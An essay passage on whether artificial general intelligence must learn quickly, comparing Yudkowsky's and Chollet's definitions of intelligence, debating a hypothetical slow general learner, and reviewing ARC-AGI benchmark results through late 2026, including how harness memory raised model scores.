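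**Optimisation power divided by resources.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2008 that intelligence is optimisation power divided by the resources used. *Optimisation power* is a system's ability to bring about outcomes that rank high in its preferences. He measures it by how rare such outcomes are. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the system achieved, it has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, because 2^10 is 1,024. He divides by resources because a process can achieve remarkable things wastefully. Evolution produced the eye, but took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of deaths to do so.

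Under Yudkowsky's definition, the slow learner's score depends on which resource one divides by. In the earlier example, a person learns a skill in 1,000 hours, and a machine learns it from 2.5 million hours of simulated practice, which takes 25 hours of calendar time and costs $70,000. Suppose both end up equally good. If the resource is experience, the machine is 2,500 times less intelligent than the person. If it is calendar time, the machine is 40 times more intelligent. If it is money, and the trainee earns $35 an hour, the machine is half as intelligent. The definition is a useful reminder that waste matters, but it can't settle the case of the slow learner unless the resource is specified.

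### Chollet's formula

François Chollet, who worked at Google at the time, chose experience. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. High skill alone proves little, in his view, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. His formula for the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is

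intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)].

The sum runs over every course of practice C that brings the system up to the required skill. The terms are these:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | How much value the examiner places on the task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as good enough |
| p(C) | The probability that the system goes through this course of practice |
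| GD | *Generalisation difficulty*: the share of the solution that comes neither from the system's starting state nor from the simplest program that does perfectly in practice |
| P | *Priors*: the share of the solution that the system contains at the start |
| E | *Experience*: the relevant new information the system receives in practice, as a multiple of the solution's length |

Chollet measures all the shares in program length. If H(S) is the length of the shortest program S that solves the task, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when X is already available, then

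GD = H(S | practice solution, starting system) ÷ H(S)

P = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] ÷ H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | system so far) − H(S | system so far, new data)] ÷ H(S), where the sum runs over the steps of practice.

GD and P lie between 0 and 1, but E can be far above 1, because information counts as new until the system absorbs it. Chollet gives the example of a quick learner that has absorbed enough after ten steps and a slow one that needs another 90. All 100 steps count as experience for the slow learner, but only the first ten count for the quick one, since it learns nothing from the rest.

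As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and two systems both start with 100 of those bits, so P = 0.1. Each lesson in a ten-lesson course contains 40 more. The systems have to work out the other 500 bits by generalising, so GD = 0.5. Suppose also that ω and θ are 1 and that both systems always succeed in the end.

The quick learner absorbs every lesson the first time. Its experience is 10 × 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4, and its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The slow learner absorbs each lesson only on its tenth time through the course, so its experience is ten times as great, or 4, and its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 4) = 0.12. The slow general learner, which has to go through the course 2,500 times, scores far lower.

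| Learner | Times through the course | P + E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slow | 10 | 4.1 | 0.12 |
| Slow general learner | 2,500 | 1,000.1 | 0.0005 |

All three end up equally skilled, and calendar time doesn't affect their scores. If the slow general learner got through its 25,000 lessons in one second, while the quick learner spent ten weeks on ten lessons, their scores would not change. AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours by playing 44 million games, would get a low score for its chess, while a system that thought about a single example for ten years and then got everything right would get a high one. Chollet listed efficiency in time, computing, energy and risk as things others might add, but left them out because he thought efficiency with information was the most useful target for research at the time.

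The slow general learner's knowledge doesn't raise its score. On a task it can already do, there is nothing left to generalise, so GD and the score are both close to zero. Prior knowledge lowers a quick learner's score too. Someone who starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits, learns 50 in a lesson and works out the last 50 scores 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05, although she needed less teaching than anyone else. A professional programmer learning a fifth language would score lower than a novice.

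For this reason, a comparison is fair only if the systems start with similar knowledge. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that require no knowledge beyond what people seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He advises against using such a test on systems with much more built-in knowledge. The slow general learner is therefore hard to test, because it knows everything humanity knows and an examiner would have to find tasks that are new to humanity as well.

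### The verdicts

Legg and Hutter, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, Yudkowsky, and Chollet defined intelligence rather than AGI. None of their four definitions sets a score at which a system becomes an AGI, so the table shows how the slow general learner would score on each.

| Definition | What it measures | Verdict on the slow general learner |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most paid work | AGI, if it can learn most paid work in advance and needs little outside help |
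| "Levels of AGI" (Morris) | Rank among skilled adults on many tasks, including learning new skills | AGI if practice is unlimited; doubtful if everyone gets the same practice |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, compared with a sample of adults | Doesn't match human generality, because it lags in learning |
| Ngo's t-AGI | Beating experts who have time *t* | AGI for short *t*, probably not for long *t* |
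| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities at 10% each | Not AGI: about 90% |
| Nilsson's educable systems | Ability to learn any human job | Qualifies, however long the education |
| *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* | Several requirements, including learning from human amounts of experience | Not AGI |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Loses reward where it must learn early; loses little where it already knows what to do |
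| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, with a clock | Average reward in a limited time | High if it acts fast enough to make up for its inefficiency |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, counting actions | Average reward in a limited number of actions | Low, though less so in a long test |
| Yudkowsky | Optimisation power divided by resources | Low per unit of experience, possibly high per day |
| Chollet | Skill gained, relative to priors and experience | Very low, however little calendar time it takes |

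## Should fast learning be required for the label?

Nobody can prove a definition false, but it can fit badly. It can include things that hardly anyone would call intelligent, or exclude humans. Most arguments over whether an AGI has to learn fast are about how well a definition fits, and the disputed case is the slow general learner.

### Tasks that nobody listed in advance

People who would require fast learning often appeal to the word "general". A general system should cope with tasks its designers never thought of, and no stock of skills, however large, covers those. Someone who had mastered every job that existed in 1980 would still have had to learn to run a website. *AI Learning Efficiency* concludes that a system bad at learning probably doesn't have general intelligence. It might have particular abilities that we would call intelligent, but without the capacity to learn, its intelligence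 would be narrow by definition.

This argument conflates being bad at learning with being unable to learn. The slow general learner could also learn to run a website, after a few million attempts. So the argument shows that an AGI must be able to learn new things, which many people on the other side accept, but not that it must learn them quickly.

Learning speed matters when new tasks keep arriving. Suppose a new task arrives every week and the system needs four weeks to learn each one. If it learns one task at a time, it will have learned 13 of the 52 by the end of the year, and it will fall further behind every year after that. It would keep up if it could learn four tasks at once, so the number of tasks it can learn at once matters as much as how long each one takes.

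Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give a more practical reason to focus on speed. If AGI means being able to *do* things, a tester needs an ever-growing list of tasks to check, but if it means being able to *learn* things, the tester can simply measure how fast the system picks up new tasks. That is a good reason to measure learning speed, but it doesn't show that fast learning is part of what "AGI" means, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't claim that it does. They think that nothing is truly general, including people, and would replace AGI with a different goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which they measure by the speed of learning.

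### Skills that have to change

A second argument for the requirement is that even familiar tasks change. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, claims that a system doesn't have a skill unless it can adapt to change quickly, from very little data. When we say that MaNa, a professional StarCraft II player, can play the game, we assume he can handle an opponent who tries something bizarre. He might lose the first few games, but he will work it out. Bouchard thinks AlphaStar had the advantage in a best-of-five match, but that a professional would win a best-of-a-hundred match spread over a month, because the professional would be learning and AlphaStar wouldn't.

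Letting AlphaStar keep learning wouldn't satisfy Bouchard. Even if AI systems can learn continually, which Bouchard grants for the sake of argument, they would still need too much data to notice a change and respond before the next one. Bouchard believes that nearly all human occupations involve this sort of continuous change, and that research involves more of it than most.

The prediction about the hundred games is plausible, but nobody has run that match. OpenAI Five, whose skills were also frozen, won more than 99% of its public games over four days, though its results might have been different over a month.

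A larger difficulty is that changes vary widely. The rules of chess have hardly changed in centuries, and a plumber who trained in 1990 can still unblock a drain. Many apparent novelties are also variations on something familiar. A system that has seen every opening tried in a hundred million games has less to adapt to than a person who has seen a few thousand games. And if a change affects many places at once, many copies of the system can learn about it together. Bouchard's argument therefore works best for changes that are large, frequent and visible to only a few observers, such as the new demands of a client who keeps changing her mind. We can conclude from it that a slow learner will be bad at some jobs, but to conclude that the learner is not general, we must also assume that those jobs are too many or too important to leave out.

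### Where the performance came from

Some people distinguish general intelligence from the good performance it produces, because other things can produce good performance too. A board-game program can perform well through something like brute-force search, and a language model can do so by copying the writing of people who have general intelligence. Wide-ranging performance is therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person. In 2003 a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project, scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as finding the missing number in a series, and could do nothing else.

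Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, described two students of competitive programming to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks AI models resemble the first student, only more so, because their developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

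The comparison counts less against the slow general learner than it seems to, because the first student spent her 10,000 hours on contests and has none left for anything else. The slow general learner has put in the equivalent of 10,000 hours on contests, on databases and on dealing with difficult colleagues. It can match the second student at work humanity already knows how to do, and would struggle only where nobody has practised.

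Having copied skills from others is a weak reason to deny a system the label. Hardly anyone rediscovers calculus, and engineers learn most of what they know from other engineers. AlphaZero copied no human games, so anyone who still denies that its skill came from intelligence has to say what the right origin would be. If they answer "fast learning", they have assumed what they were trying to show, that intelligence requires learning fast.

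A machine can perform well on familiar tasks in many different ways, so good results on them are still weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones. It is therefore sensible to test it on unfamiliar tasks. We already know that the slow general learner will learn such a task, but will take a very long time.

### Breadth and speed

The simplest argument against requiring fast learning is that "general" is the opposite of "narrow" and has nothing to do with speed. A general hospital is general because it treats many kinds of illness, however long its waiting list is. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defends a definition of this kind, in which a system is generally intelligent if it can reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of setting. On this definition, general intelligence is not a single unified capacity, so a system can have it while being far better than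 people at some things and far worse at others, possibly including learning quickly.

*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 essay signed "Gordon", applies the label on roughly these grounds. Gordon writes that in 2018 he would have expected an AGI to be able to think, plan, achieve goals and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He believes the leading models of early 2026 met this standard. He accepts that many people also expect an AGI to have solved continual learning, which these models had not. He calls them "minimum viable AGI", meaning just general enough for the label to make sense.

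Several readers disagreed. One thought the models' competence fell off steeply outside programming, the work they were most designed for. Another thought the contrast with narrow AI made the standard stricter, because a system is narrow if it can't do something a typical person can do on a computer. By that rule, a general system that learns slowly is narrow if it can't learn a new program in a morning and a typical person can.

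An AGI must be intelligent as well as general, and breadth alone doesn't make something intelligent. A national library covers nearly every subject but has no intelligence. If intelligence consists in learning efficiently, as Chollet holds, then a system that is general but learns very inefficiently has little intelligence.

But the slow general learner, unlike a library, can use its knowledge to diagnose a patient or plan a bridge, and people ordinarily call that intelligent. Psychology doesn't settle the question. The standard view is that fluid ability is closest to the general factor in human test scores, but *More than Just 1 g* describes two streams of research that seem to disagree about whether fluid or crystallised ability is closer.

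Anyone who wants to add speed to the definition has to specify which kinds of learning must be fast. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that "sample efficiency" is a crude label for several different capabilities. A system might learn a new word from one example and a new board game from fifty, but need a million to learn a new way of walking. It isn't obvious which of these should determine whether it counts as a fast learner.

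### How much work is routine?

Another argument against the requirement is that crystallised intelligence can replace most fluid intelligence, because most of what people do is routine. An experienced mechanic usually recognises a fault and doesn't have to reason it out. Even people who do reason things out at work might do as well, or better, if they could remember thousands of similar cases. Human memory limits how many cases a person can draw on, but a machine can store far more. If remembered cases can replace most reasoning, a slow learner could do nearly all the work there is, perhaps with a few gifted scientists supplying the occasional new idea. It would be odd to refuse to call such a system general because it lacks an ability that most people rarely use.

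Critics reply that people use the ability more than they notice. A shop manager's job looks routine from outside, but in her first month she has to work out which supplier is always late, which of her staff don't get on and why nobody buys anything from the back shelves. After that she can rely on what she knows. Over ten years she spends few hours on hard thinking, but she couldn't do the job without them.

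The rare steps may also matter out of proportion to their number. A system that can do 99 of the hundred steps in a research project could be enormously useful with a human partner to do the last one, but it couldn't finish the project alone.

How much work is routine in this sense is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer by watching people, because someone who solves a problem from memory may look exactly like someone who has just worked it out. The answer matters a lot to anyone who defines AGI by the work it can do, but much less to someone like Chollet, who could accept that the slow learner would replace every accountant and still say it had little intelligence.

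### Is a human being an AGI?

Sutskever thinks the term AGI misled people. It caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", so people took it to mean an AI that can do everything. Pretraining reinforced this idea because more of it made a model better at almost everything at once. People came to imagine a finished expert that could do any job on the day of its release. Sutskever told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI" by that standard, because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead.

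Sutskever would rather aim for something like a superintelligent 15-year-old who doesn't know very much but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel contrasted a mind that knows how to do every job with one that can learn to do every job. He gave OpenAI's charter as an example of the first idea, and Sutskever agreed that he was proposing the second.

One can use this to argue against requiring fast learning. If AGI means a system that is already an expert, as Sutskever believes most people have assumed, then the slow general learner is an AGI and a human is not. Fast learning is a different and possibly better goal, which we could give another name.

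Humans are the only clear example of general intelligence we have, so if a definition excludes them, it is natural to think the definition is wrong. Sutskever himself thinks the term "overshot the target". We might instead redefine AGI as a system that can learn to do every job, a standard that people at least come close to meeting.

That change alone wouldn't exclude the slow learner, which can also learn every job. The slow learner fails only if we also require it to learn as a new employee does, by starting work and improving. Patel guesses that a new researcher at Sutskever's company becomes worth having within about six months. A single copy of a system that needed 2,500 times as much experience would take 1,250 years to reach that point.

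### Which part of the system is the learner?

A language model's parameters usually stop changing when its developers release it. If we test it after that and find that it can't form new concepts, we may be testing the wrong thing. A brilliant scientist who forgot each day's work overnight would also produce few new ideas. Some people therefore regard the whole training process as the learner. That process isn't narrow, since it starts with random numbers and ends with a system that can explain contract law and write in Portuguese.

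This is a fair reply to anyone who says that such systems can't learn at all. But the training process includes developers, who choose the data, design the exercises, notice when something has gone wrong and start again. If we give the whole process credit for learning, some of the credit belongs to them, and a combination of people and computers is hardly an *artificial* general intelligence. The argument would be stronger for a system that could decide what it needed to learn and retrain itself without help.

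Users also can't normally use the training process. If a hospital buys a model and then changes its procedures, it doesn't help the nurses that the developer could in principle train a better one. The comparison with amnesia has the same limit, because we wouldn't put the scientist in charge of a new laboratory even though we wouldn't say she had lost her intelligence.

The slow learning happens during training. Counting training as part of the system shows that the system can learn, but not whether it learns fast enough.

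### Four extreme cases

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation possible within a fixed time, such as an hour. It looks up the conversation so far in a table and prints the reply. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a commenter uses such a table to argue against defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost every cognitive task a human can do. The commenter's argument is that a large enough table could handle any task a person can do through a keyboard, but only the people who made the table would be intelligent.

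The table has unlimited breadth and never learns anything, yet it would pass a test of fast learning. If the examiner invents a card game, explains the rules and starts to play, the table already contains that conversation, along with good moves, so the machine would seem to have learned the game in a minute. The case therefore supports requiring fast learning less than it seems to. It is a problem for anyone who judges intelligence purely by behaviour, whether that behaviour is doing things or learning them.

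No machine could store a reply to everything an examiner might say in an hour-long conversation. If the examiner makes a hundred remarks and has a thousand sensible choices each time, a table of replies would need about 10^300 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A slow learner with a realistic memory can't store a reply to everything, so it has to find patterns that cover many cases.

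**Exhaustive search.** In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a way to solve any problem whose answer a computer can check. The method runs every possible program, giving each one a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length, and stops when one of them produces a correct answer. If a program *n* bits long can solve the problem in time *t*, the search takes at most roughly

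2^n × t.

This method is very general but far too slow to be practical. Suppose a 100-bit program, about as long as a twelve-letter word, could solve the problem in one second. The search might need 10^30 seconds to find it, which is about three trillion times the age of the universe. Nothing from that search would speed up the next one. Bouchard cites a similar calculation, in which a perfectly efficient computer that used all the energy in the observable universe would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a random 57-character password.

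Few people would call exhaustive search an AGI, so some limit on slowness seems necessary. The slow general learner may still be within that limit. Needing 2,500 times as much experience as a person is bad, but it is far less than needing 10^30 times as much, and a developer can often make up the difference with more computers.

Patel suggests thinking of biological evolution as a search that has lasted three billion years. It has produced things as varied as wings, immune systems and echolocation through trial and error over an enormous number of organisms. Still, most people don't regard it as a general intelligence.

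People may hesitate to call evolution intelligent because it has no goals and nobody can give it a task and get back an answer, rather than because it is slow. A hypothetical machine helps separate these reasons. It takes any problem you type in, simulates a billion years of evolution and prints a good solution one second later, wasting as many trials as real evolution does. I suspect most people would be much more willing to call this machine intelligent, and they would certainly be more afraid of it. If so, they hesitate over evolution partly because it has no purpose and partly because it takes so many years, and the number of trials matters less. Chollet's definition gives the opposite result because it takes into account the number of trials but not the time they take.

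Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years but have had writing for only about 5,000. They didn't develop calculus until the seventeenth century, though a teenager can now learn it in a year. If we treat humanity as a single learner, it learned very slowly, yet people don't generally take this as evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

An advocate of fast learning can answer that humanity consists of fast learners who had few people to learn from. That is probably right, but it shows how much a person's speed depends on other people's earlier work. The teenager learns calculus from a short, well-organised version of what mathematicians took centuries to find out, rather than from raw experience. When we compare her year with a machine's millions of examples, we should ask whether the machine was also taught.

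### Learning everything "eventually"

If an AGI only has to be able to learn everything eventually, the standard has no time limit and includes processes that would never finish anything, as the search example shows.

When Yann LeCun denied that human intelligence is general, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagreed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization*, which LeCun wrote with Goldfeder and other colleagues, reports their objection that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that people have finite time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

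Hassabis and Musk's standard is very easy for a machine to meet. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could run Levin's search and, in principle, find the answer to any problem with a checkable solution, though this could take trillions of times the age of the universe. If "given enough time" is the only condition, laptops have been close to general intelligence for decades. So anyone who calls a slow general learner an AGI needs to add some time limit, even a loose one.

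### Matching human speed at everything

The first problem with the opposite standard, that an AGI must learn every task as fast as a human does, is deciding which human to use. If it is the average person, then half of all people would fail on any given task. If abilities were unrelated, a person's chance of being at or above average on all of a hundred tasks would be one in 2^100. Real abilities are correlated to some extent, so the chance is higher than that, but very few people would pass.

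What the human starts with also matters. Sutskever mentions LeCun's point that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but he adds that the teenager already has excellent vision, much of which evolution may have supplied. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. A machine that has to learn to see as well as steer is doing a different task. Sutskever doesn't believe that evolution explains everything, because people also learn mathematics and programming well, and their ancestors did neither. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning. Even so, a rule that covers every task would include those where evolution gave people a head start.

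If an AGI had to learn every skill as fast as people do, a system could miss the label for a trivial reason. For example, it might learn law, surgery and physics ten times as fast as any person, but take twice as long as a person to learn to tell wines apart by smell. Nobody would gain much by insisting that such a system isn't an AGI.

Human learning speed is a rather arbitrary standard. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Human learning may likewise seem fast only because we have nothing faster to compare it with.

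### Fast enough to keep up

A middle position is to require that an AGI learn fast enough to keep up with changes in its tasks. This sets a limit without tying it to human speed. For a task that changes at regular intervals,

share of time up to date = 1 − (time needed to catch up ÷ time between changes),

or zero if catching up takes longer than the interval.

Suppose the tax rules change once a year, and an accountant needs 20 hours of practice to get used to the new ones. The slow general learner needs 2,500 times as much, or 50,000 hours. If its copies work around the clock and share what they learn, whether they master the new rules before the next change depends on how many copies there are.

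| Learner | Time to catch up | Share of the year up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 2.5 working days | 99% |
| Slow learner, 10,000 copies | 5 hours | over 99.9% |
| Slow learner, 10 copies | 208 days | 43% |
| Slow learner, one copy | 5.7 years | never |

With 10,000 copies, the slow learner keeps up better than the accountant, provided there are 50,000 hours' worth of cases to practise on. If nobody has yet filed a return under the new rules, extra copies won't help unless the system can make up realistic cases for itself.

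The requirement gives sensible answers in the extreme cases. Exhaustive search fails it because the world will have changed before the search finishes. Evolution can keep up with a climate that cools over a million years, but not with a new tax code. People meet the requirement in most of what they do, but no human trader can react to prices that change every millisecond.

Awkwardly, this standard makes the label depend on more than the system itself. The same software might qualify as an AGI when a company runs 10,000 copies but not when a school runs one. It might also qualify in a decade of slow change but not in one of rapid change, and AI may itself speed up the change. People who think of intelligence as a property of a mind, like height in a body, will dislike this. It will matter less to those who want the label to predict what a system can do, since that does depend on how many copies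 there are and how fast things are changing.

There is also no natural cutoff between keeping up with 99% of tasks, which is surely enough, and keeping up with 5%, which surely isn't. In the discussion of *AGI is Here*, a commenter borrows an analogy from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which friends climbing a mountain walk into a cloud. They can't say exactly when they entered it, but they still need to notice when it is time to rope themselves together.

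A slow learner still has the most trouble with things that only one copy can observe, such as a new manager's habits or one patient's response to a drug, because extra copies don't help. Unless the new manager is much like others the system already knows, it fails the requirement for that job. Whether it is still an AGI depends on how many jobs are like that.

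## How well do current AI systems learn new things?

Some AI researchers argued in 2026 that language models have high crystallised intelligence and clearly lower fluid intelligence. They said the models rely on very broad knowledge and on rules of thumb that mostly work within one field. If they are right, current AI systems are a mild version of the slow general learner.

People who hold this view also divide fluid intelligence in two. One part is adapting within a session, such as working out in an afternoon how an unfamiliar program behaves. The other is learning over weeks or months from limited experience, as a new employee does when becoming good at a job. They think models are better at the first than at the second. For example, a model might understand a company's code within an hour but be no better at working on it three months later.

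On a related view, the models' fluid ability comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Pretraining gives a model a weak ability to learn from its prompt, whatever the subject. Practice on a huge number of checkable tasks then makes this ability strong, but only near the subjects the model has practised; elsewhere it stays weak. A bright person, by contrast, can often reason well about a subject she knows almost nothing about.

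Others think that pretraining supplies most of the components of intelligence and that reinforcement learning teaches the model to combine them, for example by splitting a job into parts and checking its own work. They expect the gains to spread well beyond the practised subjects, because those habits help with nearly any long task. The two sides disagree about how well a model will do on really new tasks, which François Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure.

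### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Each puzzle in the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve the next.

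People can solve many of the puzzles, but not all of them. LeGris and colleagues tested people recruited online on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and the average score was about 64%. For the harder second version, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

AI systems first did well on ARC-AGI-1 at great expense. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), so spending a hundred times as much halved the errors. The ARC-AGI-2 test was still difficult a year later. In December 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A system the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 per puzzle.

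By November 2026 AI systems had nearly solved the puzzles. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Cheap systems also improved. ARC Prize runs a contest in which entrants' programs have to work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

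With these scores, language models have almost closed the gap between their results on knowledge exams and on ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, took that gap as proof that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are separate challenges, because models got over 90% in many subjects of a standard knowledge exam but less than 20% on ARC-AGI-2. The argument looked strong at the start of the year, but the ARC-AGI-2 figure was already out of date when the survey appeared. The higher scores mean either that the models' fluid reasoning has improved a great deal or that the puzzles no longer measure it.

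There is some evidence that ARC puzzles no longer cleanly measure how well a model learns new things. A model receives each grid as rows of digits, and only the version for people has colours. Yet *ARC Prize 2025* describes Gemini 3 Deep Think referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, with the right colour for each digit, although the prompt didn't mention colours. Its training data must have included ARC puzzles. That doesn't mean it had memorised the answers, since ARC Prize keeps some puzzles hidden, but it had practised the format, unlike somebody seeing the puzzles for the first time.

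Search can also solve some unfamiliar puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that generates small candidate programs, mutates the ones that best compress the examples, and repeats. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger regard this as a modest amount of fluid intelligence. It could also mean that about a seventh of the puzzles are easy enough to solve by organised trial and error. A score on these puzzles doesn't show how many wrong rules a system considered before it found the right one.

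### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple video games. A system receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take. It isn't told which squares form an object, what the actions do or how to win. It has to try actions, see what changes, guess the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions as tests of "passive" fluid intelligence and this one as a test of adapting on the fly.

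The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people playing the same level for the first time. If people typically need 40 actions and the system needs 80, it loses marks even if it finishes. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a system gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Each action is a unit of experience, so the score measures sample efficiency almost directly.

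ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for skill at puzzles. At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this was unfair because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach however well the person played afterwards. The baseline is now the median number of actions among the people who finished the level, which is an easier target.

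Models began very badly on ARC-AGI-3, with a best verified score of 0.51% in March. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, though it already scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The gap persisted in some smaller models, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, which scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. So, at least in machines, inferring a rule from carefully chosen examples is a different skill from discovering rules by experiment.

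### What changed when the models could remember

OpenAI found GPT-5.6's low score puzzling. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, and finished the game Pokémon FireRed, yet it struggled with two-dimensional puzzle games.

Much of the problem was the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. It threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the earliest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed it to keep the reasoning from one action to the next, and had the model condense a long history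 instead of losing the start of it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* that the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and that the model wrote only a sixth as much.

ARC Prize now publishes results for two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, called the *provider adapter*, it also keeps its private reasoning and condenses long histories.

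| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of reasoning effort. With the adapter, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none", compared with 17.5% to 62.7% without it. Forgetting also raised the cost, from between $17,000 and $23,000 for the adapter runs to between $26,000 and $50,000 for the standard runs.

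Some teams have gone further and raised scores without changing the model, by building a method of investigation into the harness. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, makes a model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.33% in the ordinary harness. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because Schema replayed, at a higher reasoning setting, any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) similarly reports that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

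These results only partly settle which of the two views of reinforcement learning is right. If GPT-5.6 had failed because nobody had trained it on such games, better memory shouldn't have helped so much. It evidently had a good deal of general ability that the harness kept it from using. But the models also improved in the standard set-up, from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, and this could be because developers had them practise on similar games. Developers had plenty of material for this, since people and programs had submitted nearly a million scorecards for the public games by the time ARC Prize revised its scoring.

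It is debatable how much help from a harness is fair. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is like letting a person remember what she was just thinking, which every human player could do. Schema is more like teaching her scientific method before she starts. ARC Prize still thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, where it must decide for itself what to write down. That is a reasonable test of note-taking, but a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly at it.

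### Do they learn these games faster than people?

By ARC Prize's measure, leading AI models can learn new games about as efficiently as people. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they could solve the games. Systems that rely on brute force still do, but the leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person.

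Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It used shorthand to record where things were, what each control did and which moves had to come next. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where it could also write and run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict patrols and check its predictions against what it saw. People in the baseline study had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad, so the runs without code are the fairer comparison.

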